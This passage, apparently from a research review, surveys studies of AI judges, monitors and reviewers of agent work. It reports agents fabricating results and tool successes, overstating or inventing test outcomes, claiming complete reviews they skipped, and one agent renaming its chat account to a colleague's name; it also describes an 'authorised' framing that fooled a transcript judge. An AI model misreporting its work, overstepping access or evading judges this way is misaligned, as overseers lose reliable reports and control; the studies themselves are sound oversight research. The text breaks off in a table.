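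The judge could work out page size, copy length and the other features from the site's files, but it didn't know how visitors respond to them. It saw its own past verdicts but never learned whether they had been right. A judge that received the signup counts from earlier cycles might have worked out some of the weights, but Park and Choi did not test one. Moving from self-judgment to the judge cut the miss rate from 100% to 40%, but they tried only one judge model, so the experiment cannot show how much a better one would help.

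### Whether real visitors are as hard to predict

Park and Choi answer the objection about simulated visitors by arguing that real visitors are unpredictable too. Companies test website changes with A/B tests, which show different versions to randomly chosen visitors and compare the results. Kohavi (2012), whose team built Microsoft's system for such tests, wrote that only a third of the ideas tested there improved the measure they were meant to improve. Since somebody had thought each idea worth building, this shows that plausible ideas often fail, but a good judge might still be able to pick out the third that work.

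The best evidence on that comes from *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), written for a company that sells AI assessments of web pages. Gemini 3 Flash predicted the winners of 330 real A/B tests from screenshots. Its chance-corrected agreement with the results was 0.14, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the tests with statistically significant results it was 0.11, and the true value could be zero. A more expensive model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did no better on the 159 tests that both judged. Fifteen human experts also scored at chance, although they agreed with each other fairly often. The finding is more credible because it goes against the company's commercial interest.

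Other researchers have had more success. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 78% in predicting the conclusions of a wide range of field experiments. That figure isn't comparable with Dooskin's, because it includes correct guesses. The method was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%, so repeating a prediction would not reveal most of its errors.

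Judge quality matters more in machine learning. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) gave five models the current code and a proposed change, much the same evidence that Park and Choi's judge had. The models predicted whether the change would help or hurt with 69% to 82% accuracy. The outcomes explained 49% of the variation in the best model's predictions but only 13% in the weakest model's. More reasoning improved the three strongest models' predictions. A better judge can therefore make up for some missing evidence in a field it knows well, though Bansal and colleagues conclude that predictions cannot yet replace running the experiments.

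### When the measure is slow or missing

Real signups are also harder to use than simulated ones. The simulator gave immediate results without noise, while a real site has to wait for enough visitors. By a common rule of thumb, a company needs about 54,000 visitors per version to distinguish a signup rate of 3.3% from one of 3%. An evaluator that accepted every change followed by a rise in signups would accept many whose rise was due to chance, and one that required statistical significance would reject many real improvements. Park and Choi acknowledge the problem and suggest accepting changes based on a range of likely effects. Their rule also blocks maintenance work that leaves signups unchanged, and any plan that has to lower signups before raising them.

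Many goals have no equivalent of a signup count. Nobody can query a database to find out whether a legal memo is sound or a research direction is promising. Park and Choi reply that their argument covers open-ended goals whose success can be observed in the world, and that somebody who knows the service has to choose the measure. They advise against choosing one while it is still unclear what counts as success. Their experiment therefore offers little guidance for open-ended work with no reliable measure.

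The idea for the study came from a real consumer web service that an agent had run for about six weeks. The agent evaluated 57 of its own 61 cycles and accepted all 57. Over the same period, visits, signups, payments and search listings were zero or flat. The agent noticed the stagnation, but its rule was to accept a cycle if it produced a new analytical idea, so it could count an analysis of the stagnation as progress.

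When the operators switched to a rule based on real outcomes and had an outside program enforce it, the agent spent its next cycles shipping changes instead of writing analysis. Park and Choi treat this as motivation, not as evidence of cause. The operators changed the rule and the evaluator together, so a bad rule alone could explain the original failure, whether or not the reviewer was badly informed. Shipping more changes also doesn't necessarily lead to more signups.

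### The same judge with more evidence

Several larger studies have tested the same argument on tasks with known answers. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had models judge 516 agent runs, both from the record alone and with tools for searching the web or inspecting the files, databases and applications involved. Tools raised the scores of the two models tested both ways by about 13 points, on a 100-point scale that combines precision and recall. DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools scored 77.3, slightly above the best model without them, Gemini 3 Pro at 75.1. The choice of judge also mattered a great deal, since scores without tools ranged from 53.5 to 75.1, a larger difference than the tools made.

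Evidence mattered even more for text. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested three judges on whether documents supported particular claims. Their accuracy, averaged across good and bad claims, was 57% to 59% without the documents, where guessing gives 50%, and 78% to 80% with them. Even the most expensive judge could not make up for missing documents. When a model revised its answers on the advice of a judge that had not seen the instructions, the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. Simply telling the model to revise raised the share to 87%. Most of the paper's advance numerical predictions failed, so its measurements deserve more confidence than the theory behind them.

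When people can specify success exactly, the reviewer may not need to be a language model. In *OpenComputer* (2026), programs that read the state of an application agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 desktop tasks, compared with 95 for a language-model judge. The judge could easily miss an agent typing two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of separate cells. But people have to write such programs in advance.

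However, judges that have the evidence can still accept false claims of success. Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes judges that did so even when the task required writing data and the record held only read requests. GPT-4o did better when explicitly reminded that such runs cannot succeed, but still far worse than a purpose-built detector.

The closest test of Park and Choi's argument is by Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*. They gave one model either the transcript of an agent's run or tools for inspecting what the run had left behind, and asked whether the agent had done harm. The results depended on the setting:

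| Setting | Harms caught from the transcript | Harms caught from the world state |
|---|---|---|
| File system | 68% | 89% |
| Web browser | 23% | 95% |
| Desktop computer use | 67% | 64% |

The judge that read the transcript did slightly better on the desktop tasks because some harms there left no trace in the world state. For example, an agent might obey a malicious instruction without changing anything. The judge that read the world state also raised more false alarms, on 14 of 86 harmless desktop runs compared with 6 for the transcript judge. Across the three settings, each judge caught harms that the other missed, and together they caught 86% of the harms. Their misses had a correlation of about 0.26, so even a second copy of the same model can catch more harms if it sees different evidence.

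Setia and colleagues also tested the effect of framing directly. They added a long statement to the request saying that the action was authorised, but kept the agent's command and its result the same. The transcript judge caught the harm in 4 of 6 runs without the statement and 1 of 6 with it. The world-state judge caught it in all 6 runs either way. Six runs are too few to rule out chance, but for most of the harms that the transcript judge missed in the file-system and browser settings, mentions of permission, instructions or routine work also appeared in its reasons.

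Giving one judge both kinds of evidence worked less well than combining two separate verdicts. On the desktop tasks, the judge with both caught 69% of the harms, while the two separate judges together caught 77% but also raised false alarms on 15 of the 86 harmless runs. The judge with both also investigated less, averaging 12.6 tool calls per run, compared with 24.1 for the judge without a transcript.

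## Ninety-five failed runs of multi-agent systems

Park and Choi's judge went wrong because it had no access to the decisive number, but agents also fail when they have the decisive evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs to find where each error began, whether anything in the record contradicted it, and how the agents responded.

The paper's opening example comes from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software company, and is not one of the 95 runs. An agent running on Amazon's Nova Pro model had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, copy the repository and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up in the directory. It then guessed two web addresses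 and ran two searches, without success. Next it opened a private conversation with a different colleague, Mike Chen, and began its message "Hi Alex". For the next 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for Alex's reply. The run ended after 22 minutes. The agent had not copied the repository, and its account still had the wrong name.

Few of these steps look alarming on their own. Administrators rename accounts, the message was polite, and waiting harms nobody. Both mistakes were easy to see, because the directory now listed two Alex Turners and Mike Chen's name was at the top of the conversation, but nothing in the run prompted the agent to look.

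Wang and colleagues suggest three remedies: a ban on editing the user directory during this task, a check that the recipient is the right person, and a rule requiring a call for help after a fixed number of identical waiting turns. Simple software could enforce all three. Returning the agent to an earlier state would not have been enough, because the account would still be renamed in the company's system.

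### Two collections and a model as annotator

Of the 95 runs, 88 come from Who&When, the dataset behind *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). It contains 184 failed attempts by teams of agents to answer questions from two benchmarks for AI assistants. Magentic-One, a team in which an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file reader, a coder and a terminal agent, made 58 of the attempts. In the other 126, a manager called CaptainAgent assembled a group of "experts" for each question. For each failure, human labellers marked the agent responsible and the decisive mistake. The remaining seven runs come from MAD, a small collection of logs from several other systems, and are too few to analyse separately.

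Wang and colleagues wrote a four-page protocol with 38 fields to fill in for each run. The main ones cover:

- the origin, which is the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure;
- the symptom, which is the step where the team gives its failing answer or the run ends;
- any evidence before the symptom that contradicted the error, and what the agents did with it;
- who flagged a problem, if anyone, and whether the response removed the faulty belief, plan or data;
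- which controls could have caught the error.

For each run, a fresh instance of Claude read the whole log and filled in the record. Claude completed 96 of the 203 logs within the study's budget, and one of those runs had a correct answer, leaving 95 failed runs. Claude had to cite a place in the log for every step it named, so a reader can check it. But no person annotated a sample for comparison, and Claude rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the 95 runs.

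The human labels in Who&When, which Claude did not use, are the closest thing to an outside check. The step Claude identified as the origin of the failure was within one step of the human-labelled mistake in 59% of runs (66% of the short CaptainAgent runs and 45% of the long Magentic-One runs). Some disagreement is expected because the human labellers were looking for the step whose correction would have saved the run. Claude chose an earlier step than the labellers did in 37 of the 88 runs, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the assumption behind the labelled step.

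### Where the errors began

In the Who&When runs, the median error occurred 18% of the way through, which was often the second or third step because many of the runs were short. The median gap between an error's origin and its symptom was 67% of the run, but this figure is less informative because the protocol places the symptom at the final answer or the end of the run. Any early error therefore has a long gap, even if a careful reader could have spotted it immediately.

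Forty of the 95 errors, the largest group, were wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information. Another 25 were fabrications, such as a lookup that never happened or a placeholder like "path_to_local_copy" passed to a tool that then reported success. In ten CaptainAgent runs, the manager gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task. The experts then worked on a question the user hadn't asked, and any expert that checked the answer checked it against that same question.

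Claude labeled 44 of these runs "incorrect verification", meaning a check took place and approved something it shouldn't have. The errors behind those approvals were 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, 6 garbled handoffs, 4 misread observations and 2 defective briefs. A reviewer needs different evidence to catch each kind. For example, it has to find out where a fact came from to catch a fabrication, and see the user's original request to catch a garbled handoff.

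### Evidence that nobody used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 41 of those, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In 19 more, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. Wang and colleagues describe these 60 runs, 88% of the 68, as cases in which no agent acted on the evidence. In one, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In seven other runs, agents acted on the evidence, but the runs still failed.

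A problem was flagged in 29 of the 95 runs (31%). The flag came from the agent at fault or its orchestrator in 17 runs, a tool or verifier in 9, and another agent in 3. In 14 other runs, an agent expressed doubt, for example by writing "please verify", but nobody followed up. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or writing a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the faulty state, and none removed all of it.

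The study's design nearly guarantees that last result. If a response had fully cleared the error, the run might well have succeeded and so not been in a collection of failures. The protocol also records only errors whose consequences reached the failure, which excludes any that the agents fully repaired. The agents did make such repairs. In 11 runs, Claude placed the origin later than the human labellers had, mostly because the agents had fixed the labelled mistake and then failed because of another one.

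The study therefore describes what failures look like but cannot show how often agents catch their errors. The 72% has a similar limitation, because Wang and colleagues did not examine any successful runs. Those runs may contain just as much contrary evidence, which the agents then use.

### A loop detector that left the belief in place

Magentic-One includes in-loop review. Its orchestrator keeps a progress ledger, and when it notes there that the team is stuck in a loop, it writes a new plan. As a result, something flagged a problem in 41% of the Magentic-One runs, compared with 25% of the CaptainAgent runs. But the new plan typically gave the team something else to do without correcting the mistaken belief that caused the loop, and the team soon got stuck in another way.

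Suppose, in an invented example, that the team wrongly assumes a museum's website lists its ticket prices from 2010. The web surfer keeps scrolling through the same page until the orchestrator detects the repetition and changes the plan to use the site's search box. The repetition stops, but the search can't find prices that the site doesn't have. The orchestrator correctly detected that the team was stuck, but it didn't check whether the website had the information.

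Wang and colleagues use a small mathematical model to show why this matters. At each step, a run without errors has a probability *q* of developing one. A run with an error has a probability *r* of clearing it and a probability *b* of failing irreversibly. With *q* = 0.03 and *b* = 0.05, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps if errors are never cleared (*r* = 0), and about 60% survive if *r* = 0.25. These values are illustrative. A detector raises *r* only if the response to it clears the error, so even a perfect loop detector would not improve survival if the response left the mistaken belief in place.

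Some Magentic-One runs had no chance to recover because the review step crashed. In 26 of the 58, the model provider's content filter rejected the orchestrator's call to update its ledger, which ended the run. In 25 of those, the software running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of the 25. Wang and colleagues found these crashes with a text search of all 184 logs, so the count doesn't depend on Claude's judgment. The crashes complicate the account of the loop detector, since they may have contributed as much as the new plan to some of the failures.

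### Controls that might have caught the errors

For each run, Claude listed every control that could have seen the error and reached the faulty state, and picked the most direct one. These are the most relevant results:

| Control | Runs it would have reached (of 95) | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge reading the unused evidence | 70 | 11 |
| Task requirements and limits fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
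| Checking beliefs against the environment | 41 | 17 |
| Rule for stopping stalled runs | 38 | 14 |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Tests | 20 | 8 |

Independent judges rank first because a judge can read anything in the log, and most of the logs contained evidence against the error. This result is largely the 72% finding restated, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. By "independent" they mean mainly that the judge reads evidence the working agent did not use. More specific controls were often more direct. For example, a rule against storing claims without a source would have rejected most of the fabrications.

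All of this is inferred from transcripts. Wang and colleagues did not rerun any of the teams with a judge added, and they say they don't know whether a given control would have prevented a given failure. Unlike a judge working during a run, Claude could read the whole log and knew that the run had failed. The agents that overlooked the evidence were language models too. A separate judge might do better because its only job would be to look for contradictions, but this study doesn't test that.

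The study also cannot measure a false-alarm rate, because it includes no successful runs that a judge could have interrupted by mistake. The ranking depends on how the protocol defines each control. The protocol assigns 31 runs to human review and 70 to the model judge, even though a person with the whole log could see anything the judge could see.

Earlier attempts at automated diagnosis are a reason for caution. Wang and colleagues report that the best method in the original Who&When study identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step 14.2%. Newer models may do much better, and a judge can stop a run without knowing exactly where it went wrong. But in 27 of the 95 runs, Claude found no contrary evidence before the failure. A judge reading those transcripts would have had to spot the error without such evidence, and an evaluator that reads the world state might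 have been more useful.

A correct verdict also has to change what happens next, and agents do not always change course when criticized. Going back to an earlier point would have been enough to fix 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agents would have repeated it after going back.

The Who&When runs date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may well use evidence better. None of the 95 runs did damage outside the sandbox, so they offer little guidance on irreversible actions, such as deleting a colleague's branches.

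### Agents that overstate their own checks

A reviewer that relies on another agent's report of a test may approve untested work. Wang and colleagues describe such a case in HyperAgent, a team of agents that was fixing a slider in the plotting library Matplotlib. The executor agent ran a test script that opened an interactive window, so the only output was a message about fonts. The executor reported that the problem "has been resolved" but ended its report with "The above output is just an example". The planner agent thanked it for the test results and closed the task.

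*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) shows how common such claims can be in a set of runs that includes successful ones. The team works at Explyt, which makes a coding assistant. Their benchmark has 16 Java programming scenarios, each run once with a neutral simulated user and once with an irritable one, for 32 runs per agent. After each run, GPT-5.4 reviews the transcript and a summary of the code changes, compilation errors and recent commands, using five separate criteria. Automatic checks, such as running the project's tests, provide a separate verdict.

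The full report published for a single agent covers Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In 13 of 32 reviews of its working habits, the judge found overstated or unverifiable claims about checks. In 16 of 32 reviews of how pleasant it was to work with, the judge found inaccurate, overstated or poorly supported claims about the state of the work. Many runs appear in both counts. In some, the agent reported success although the output showed failed checks. In one, it said it had fixed a bug, but the recorded changes did not include the fix.

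These cases support Wang and colleagues' argument that a separate reader can find evidence the agent ignored. They also show why a judge can't treat every overstatement as a failure. The agent passed the automatic checks in 23 of the 32 runs and failed them in 9. So at least 7 of the 16 runs with inaccurate claims passed, and a judge that stopped all 16 would have interrupted some acceptable work.

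Podivilov and colleagues have not published a study of how well their judge agrees with people, so its miss rate and false-alarm rate are unknown. Gemini was also one of the weaker agents, scoring 54.5 on their quality index, compared with 81.5 for Claude Opus 4.7 in the same software. They report similar overstatements in their comparison of two DeepSeek models but give no overall rate. Results also depend on the choice of judge. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each compared runs by an agent from each family, each preferred its own family's agent in 18% of comparisons and the other's in 5%.

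These reviews sometimes traced a failure to something other than the agent, as did the search that found Magentic-One's crashes. Kimi K2.6 came last on the leaderboard, with a score of 28.1, but the reviews showed that most of its problems came from malformed tool requests. Podivilov and colleagues attribute these requests to a fault at the service that supplied the model.

Other studies that Wang and colleagues cite suggest the problem is wider. Smyth and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. Kraishan (2026) introduced faults into agents' tools and found that agents flagged explicit errors in 91% of trials but plausible wrong values in only 59%. So a reviewer that waits for the agent to report problems will miss many of the less obvious ones.

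### How errors spread with and without a coordinator

A team's coordinator can also act as its reviewer by checking each agent's work before combining it. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this with nine models on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. They kept the tools and prompts the same and tried to match the computing budgets. In the "independent" teams, three agents worked separately and the software joined their outputs without comparing them. In the "centralised" teams, an orchestrator directed three agents and checked their work over up to five rounds.

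| Structure | Error amplification in the logs | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Agents that debate each other | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Coordinator plus direct messages between agents | 5.1 | 45.2% |

The amplification figures estimate, from the text in the logs, how much extra work coordination failures cause. The figure of 17 for independent teams therefore does not mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The average success rates imply that independent teams failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent (63.0% of tasks against 53.4%), and that centralised teams failed about as often as a single agent. Once Kim, Gu and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification did not significantly predict performance on its own.

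The coordinator seemed to catch some kinds of error. Agents left out information they needed in 15.8–25.2% of cases at baseline, 24.1% with independent teams and 8.3% with a coordinator. Contradictions also fell, from a baseline of 12.3–18.7% to 9.1% with a coordinator. This fits Wang and colleagues' view that somebody should read the evidence that individual agents overlook. But the independent teams are a weak comparison because they had no step for comparing answers. The centralised teams also took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent (27.7 against 7.2) for about the same average success.

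The averages also combine very different results across tasks. A coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1% on financial research, where agents could investigate separate questions in parallel. On a Minecraft crafting task, where each step depends on the last, a coordinator lowered the rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. It split simple jobs unnecessarily, for example by assigning one agent to look up a recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see.

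A coordinator can also spread errors of its own, as CaptainAgent's manager did when it gave its team the wrong task. Zhou and colleagues (2026), also cited by Wang and colleagues, introduced faults into messages between agents. Flat teams completed 53% of their tasks, while hierarchical teams completed about 3%. In the flat teams, the correct information could still reach an agent by another route.

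## Research agents that consulted AI reviewers

Many of the teams that Wang and colleagues examined failed because no agent mentioned the evidence in front of it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by contrast, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carried on in the same direction even though AI reviewers repeatedly told them that their research papers weren't good enough. The reviewers' reasons were often the same ones that human experts later gave.

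### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a research paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

One question, "Personas", was whether developers can measure, combine and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that, without access to the right answers, goes off when TabPFN's accuracy falls on new data and stays silent when the data change without reducing accuracy. The design also had to depend on something particular to this type of model.

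Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, plus $3,000 in model credits, rented graphics processors and web access. Their instructions were to get reviews from a subagent and three outside AI tools: the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the CMU Paper Reviewer and refine.ink. The subagent saw only the finished PDF and the review form used by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

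This is in-loop review, since the agents chose when to ask and the verdicts came back to them. The subagent did not read the agents' reasoning or logs, which avoids some of the problems of reviewing in the same conversation. But it saw only a paper the agent had written, so it couldn't compare the paper with the experiments.

The agents handled the engineering without help, apart from one software bug that Kirgis and colleagues had to patch. They repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The original authors rejected both papers, giving the Personas paper 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject").

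### The AI reviews beside the human ones

The subagent never recommended accepting either paper. (Kirgis and colleagues put the number of revision rounds at fifteen in one place and at "dozens" in another.) They compared its final reviews with those of the experts and found a lot of overlap:

| Paper | Human expert's criticism | Agent's final self-review |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | With equal capacity, changing the weights works no better than an existing method | No clear claim about control, only about measurement |
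| Personas | The main traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and the easiest possible case |
| Personas | Scoring traits by vocabulary may be circular | A fixed word list may measure topic instead of verbosity |
| Personas | Little justification for the small training sets | Training on a harmless tone makes the lack of harmful actions nearly true by definition |
| Personas | Dense, heavily hedged writing | A 40-line block of hedges that argues with imaginary reviewers |
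| TabPFN | A few failed signals don't prove that no signal works | Six failed statistics don't establish that there is no advantage |
| TabPFN | The proposed test repeats earlier work | The method is off-the-shelf and largely confirms what people already believed |
| TabPFN | Irrelevant engineering details and too little validation | The comparison uses the agent's own versions of rival methods, not the released code |

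The AI reviews understated how serious these problems were. The subagent mostly returned "Weak Reject" for papers that the experts considered hopeless. It listed the most damaging objections, such as the hand-picked and artificial examples, alongside many minor ones. The agents gave them all similar weight. The experts were also more specific about originality. Viet Nguyen, who graded the TabPFN paper, named two earlier papers that the agent's test appeared to copy. He also noticed that the main text and an appendix described the test differently.

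A long list of comments can make it harder to tell which ones matter. Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) compared its reviewer with others on 78 papers. It reports that its own tool averaged 4.7 comments per paper at 95.5% precision, while Stanford's averaged 11.1 at 59.8%. By those figures, a typical Stanford review has six or seven sound comments and four or five unsound ones, which the agent has to tell apart. The figures deserve some caution because CMU was testing its own tool.

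The Stanford tool was also the most lenient reviewer, and it recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited its recommendations in their final reports, although the other reviewers disagreed. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the tool on 200 submissions to ICLR, another leading AI conference. They read its reviews as favouring acceptance for 76% of the papers the conference had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected. If all the conference's decisions were correct, the tool had a miss rate of 52% (bad papers it favoured) and a false-alarm rate of 24% (good papers it did not favour).

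Conference decisions are sometimes wrong. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers they both judged. Even so, approval from an AI reviewer that also rates half of the rejected papers favorably is weak evidence that a draft is ready.

The subagent's record is also hard to interpret, because it rejected everything and both papers deserved rejection. A reviewer that rejected every paper without reading it would have done equally well. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish the subagent's accuracy.

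### Finding a fault and changing course

A miss rate covers only whether the reviewer finds a fault. Whether the work improves also depends on the agent's response. If a reviewer misses a share *m* of the faults, and the agent properly repairs a share *c* of the ones it hears about, then:

share of faults repaired = (1 − *m*) × *c*

Suppose *m* is 20% and *c* is 10%. The agent then repairs 8% of the faults, and a perfect reviewer would raise that to only 10%. With the original reviewer, raising *c* to 50% would bring the share of faults repaired to 40%.

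The agents' *c* was close to zero for faults in the research design. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents typically answered fundamental criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. This did little to satisfy Nguyen, who praised the TabPFN paper's honesty and its account of its limitations but still gave it the lowest possible score. AI reviewers may be more lenient here, since Zhang and colleagues noticed that they credited candour about negative results as a strength where human reviewers would not.

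The agents did more than add caveats, though. After the Personas paper's first review gave it 3 out of 10, the agent ran the stronger experiments the reviewer demanded. It later compared its method with a rival on equal terms, and the result overturned the paper's headline claim. It also spent nine hours of the final day testing a new method, which failed. In the TabPFN run, a replication seemed to reverse the main finding until the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which subagents had invented or misrepresented results, and the main agent caught all five before the final draft.

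The agents could correct a number, run another test or give up a claim, but they didn't start over and look for a better approach. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and discarded them all within fourteen hours, then never looked for a seventh, although more than 100 hours remained. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both could have asked a subagent that didn't know about the failed attempts to start again, but they rarely did. Both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

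Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to a lack of creative problem solving, though some of their coauthors prefer other explanations, such as getting locked into an early belief. The task may also have contributed, because it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had nothing worth publishing. An earlier study, *Feedback Friction* (2025), found that language models often fail to fully take in outside feedback. It ruled out several causes, including the model's confidence and the complexity of the reasoning, but did not find a definite explanation.

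The timing of the review probably matters too. The subagent read a finished PDF after the agent had chosen its traits, data and methods, and rewording a paper takes much less work than redoing one. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) used AI reviewers at two points. In five runs, an agent on GPT-6.1 Sol chose its own research question, did the study and wrote a paper. A second OpenAI model criticised the agent's five best candidate questions before the main study began. After the first draft, a reviewer on Claude Opus 5.5 reran the analysis from the agent's records and listed its findings.

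The early critic made 119 comments over the five runs, and the agent adopted 89 of them at least partly. In every run, the adopted comments changed what the study measured or what it used for comparison. For example, one study switched its reference data from a map produced by a classifier to farmers' own declarations, because calibrating and validating on the same map would have hidden the map's errors. Such changes are much easier to make before an experiment than after it.

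The critic never changed which question the agent chose, at least partly because the agent had instructions not to base its choice on the critic's rankings or suggested topics.

The later reviewer made 40 findings, and the agent adopted 29 in full and 11 in part. The most serious finding concerned a study of whether satellite data helped match similar wetlands. Scrambled satellite data had changed the results as much as the real data, and the agent had ignored its own rule to qualify the claim if that happened. The agent then rewrote the main result to say the benefit was not established.

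These agents responded much better than those of Kirgis and colleagues, but their reviewer asked for easier changes. Most of its main findings were about interpretation, which an agent can fix by rewriting. It also had the records and could rerun the analysis. The reviewer did not check the revised papers. Two other AI models, which read only the final papers, still gave them low marks for novelty and generality. Fujimura did not have the papers scored before and after review, so the review's effect on their quality is unknown.

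### A repeat, and the limits of two cases

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 had caused the earlier problems. This time, whenever the agent stopped with budget left, another instance of GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the PDF, and an outer program gave the agent the review and resumed the run.

The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses. That left only a few hundred dollars for writing, enough for a couple of rounds of revision. The reviewer again rejected its drafts, and Kirgis and colleagues again found weak experiments and no novel contribution. The agent did improve in one way: it found a dataset with a real shift instead of relying almost entirely on artificial ones. One more run can't show how common the failure is, but it makes it less likely that the cause was a fault specific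 to OpenClaw.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The Personas review includes an aside, marked as unsuitable for a real review, that the agent had missed the point of the grader's own paper. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. These are good reasons not to give much weight to the difference between a 1 and a 3.

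They matter less for the finding about feedback, which comes mainly from the logs and the AI reviews. An OpenClaw bug is more relevant to that finding, because it forced 14 resets of the agent's session in the TabPFN run and 5 in the Personas run. The agent lost some of its context at each reset, which might have included earlier criticism. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this made much difference, since the two runs failed in similar ways. Newer models have since come out, and two machine learning questions are a small sample of research.

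### A monitor that can demote a result or reopen a run

In the OpenClaw runs, an agent could declare its work finished regardless of what the reviewers had written. In the control loop that Srinivasan and Paragiri built for their wildfire agent, a run ends only when the monitoring program records a final status, even if the agent has already given its final report. The monitor also controls the agent's terminal, so it can always send instructions or continue the run.

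After an evaluation, the judge receives a summary of the evidence. The required audit covers where a candidate helps, where it does harm and how those places differ. The judge assigns the candidate a role, such as a high scorer that fails the regional test or a candidate that scores well and passes it, and advises whether to intervene. The monitor then does nothing, sends a correction or reopens the run.

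The audit is there because the agent optimises a single score averaged over the whole world. The simulation predicted too much burning in several regions that rarely burn, so an easy way to raise the score was to suppress fire in general. That also suppresses it in boreal forests, which really do burn. In the clearest run, the agent produced two versions of the same idea:

| Candidate | Global score | Change in boreal score | Judge's decision |
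|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 | Reject |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 | Accept |

The global scores differ by 0.0007, which Srinivasan and Paragiri consider noise, while the boreal scores differ by 0.082. Anyone choosing by the global score would have picked the candidate that performed much worse on boreal forests.

Srinivasan and Paragiri compared a demanding base prompt that already required regional checks, the same prompt with a paragraph encouraging the agent to borrow mechanisms from other fields, and the control loop. The extra paragraph led the agent to combine mechanisms sooner, but the agent still stopped after one shallow pass and got no better results. An agent with only the base prompt found a real mechanism but worsened results in the boreal regions. The paper gives no average results for each condition, and one of its strongest candidates came from a run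 without the loop.

It is unclear whether the loop helps because the judge is independent or because it can reopen a run. The judge may have rejected the aggressive candidate because it had not produced it, but it was also following an audit that made it consider regional harm. The same model might have reached the same verdict about its own work if it had been required to fill in the same audit. None of the three conditions tests this possibility.

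The power to reopen explains the other two interventions better. In both, the agent tried to stop and the loop made it continue. A simple program that replied "keep searching" might have done the same, but Srinivasan and Paragiri did not test one. One of these runs still ended with the original model as its answer, so the extra search ruled out some alternatives without improving the simulation. Separating the two explanations would take at least two more conditions, one with a judge that can comment but not reopen, and one with a program that can reopen without a judge.

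The repeat by Kirgis and colleagues combined a fresh reviewer with the power to resume the run, and the paper still failed. The wildfire agent had an easier job once the judge objected, because it had already produced the gentler candidate and the loop only had to choose it. The TabPFN agent had no better paper to choose and would have had to think of a new approach. Srinivasan and Paragiri accept that their loop governs decisions and does not produce candidates.

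### Self-review at set points

An agent can also review its own work when software prompts it to. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, added such a system to Codex. When the agent reads a plan it intends to carry out, the software prompts it to look for important choices that the plan leaves open. When the agent tries to end its response, the software checks whether another review is due. A tool failure or a significant change of method triggers a comparison between the plan and what the agent did. Carrying out a plan, making ten tool calls or working for five minutes triggers a check of whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

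The agent does the reviewing, but it has to open the relevant code and execution records first and may not rely on its own summary. An ordinary program helps by grouping related pieces of evidence and linking them to their sources. Sun and colleagues tried the system on five tasks based on documented problems, running each task once with it and once without:

| Problem | Without the reviews | With the reviews |
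|---|---|---|
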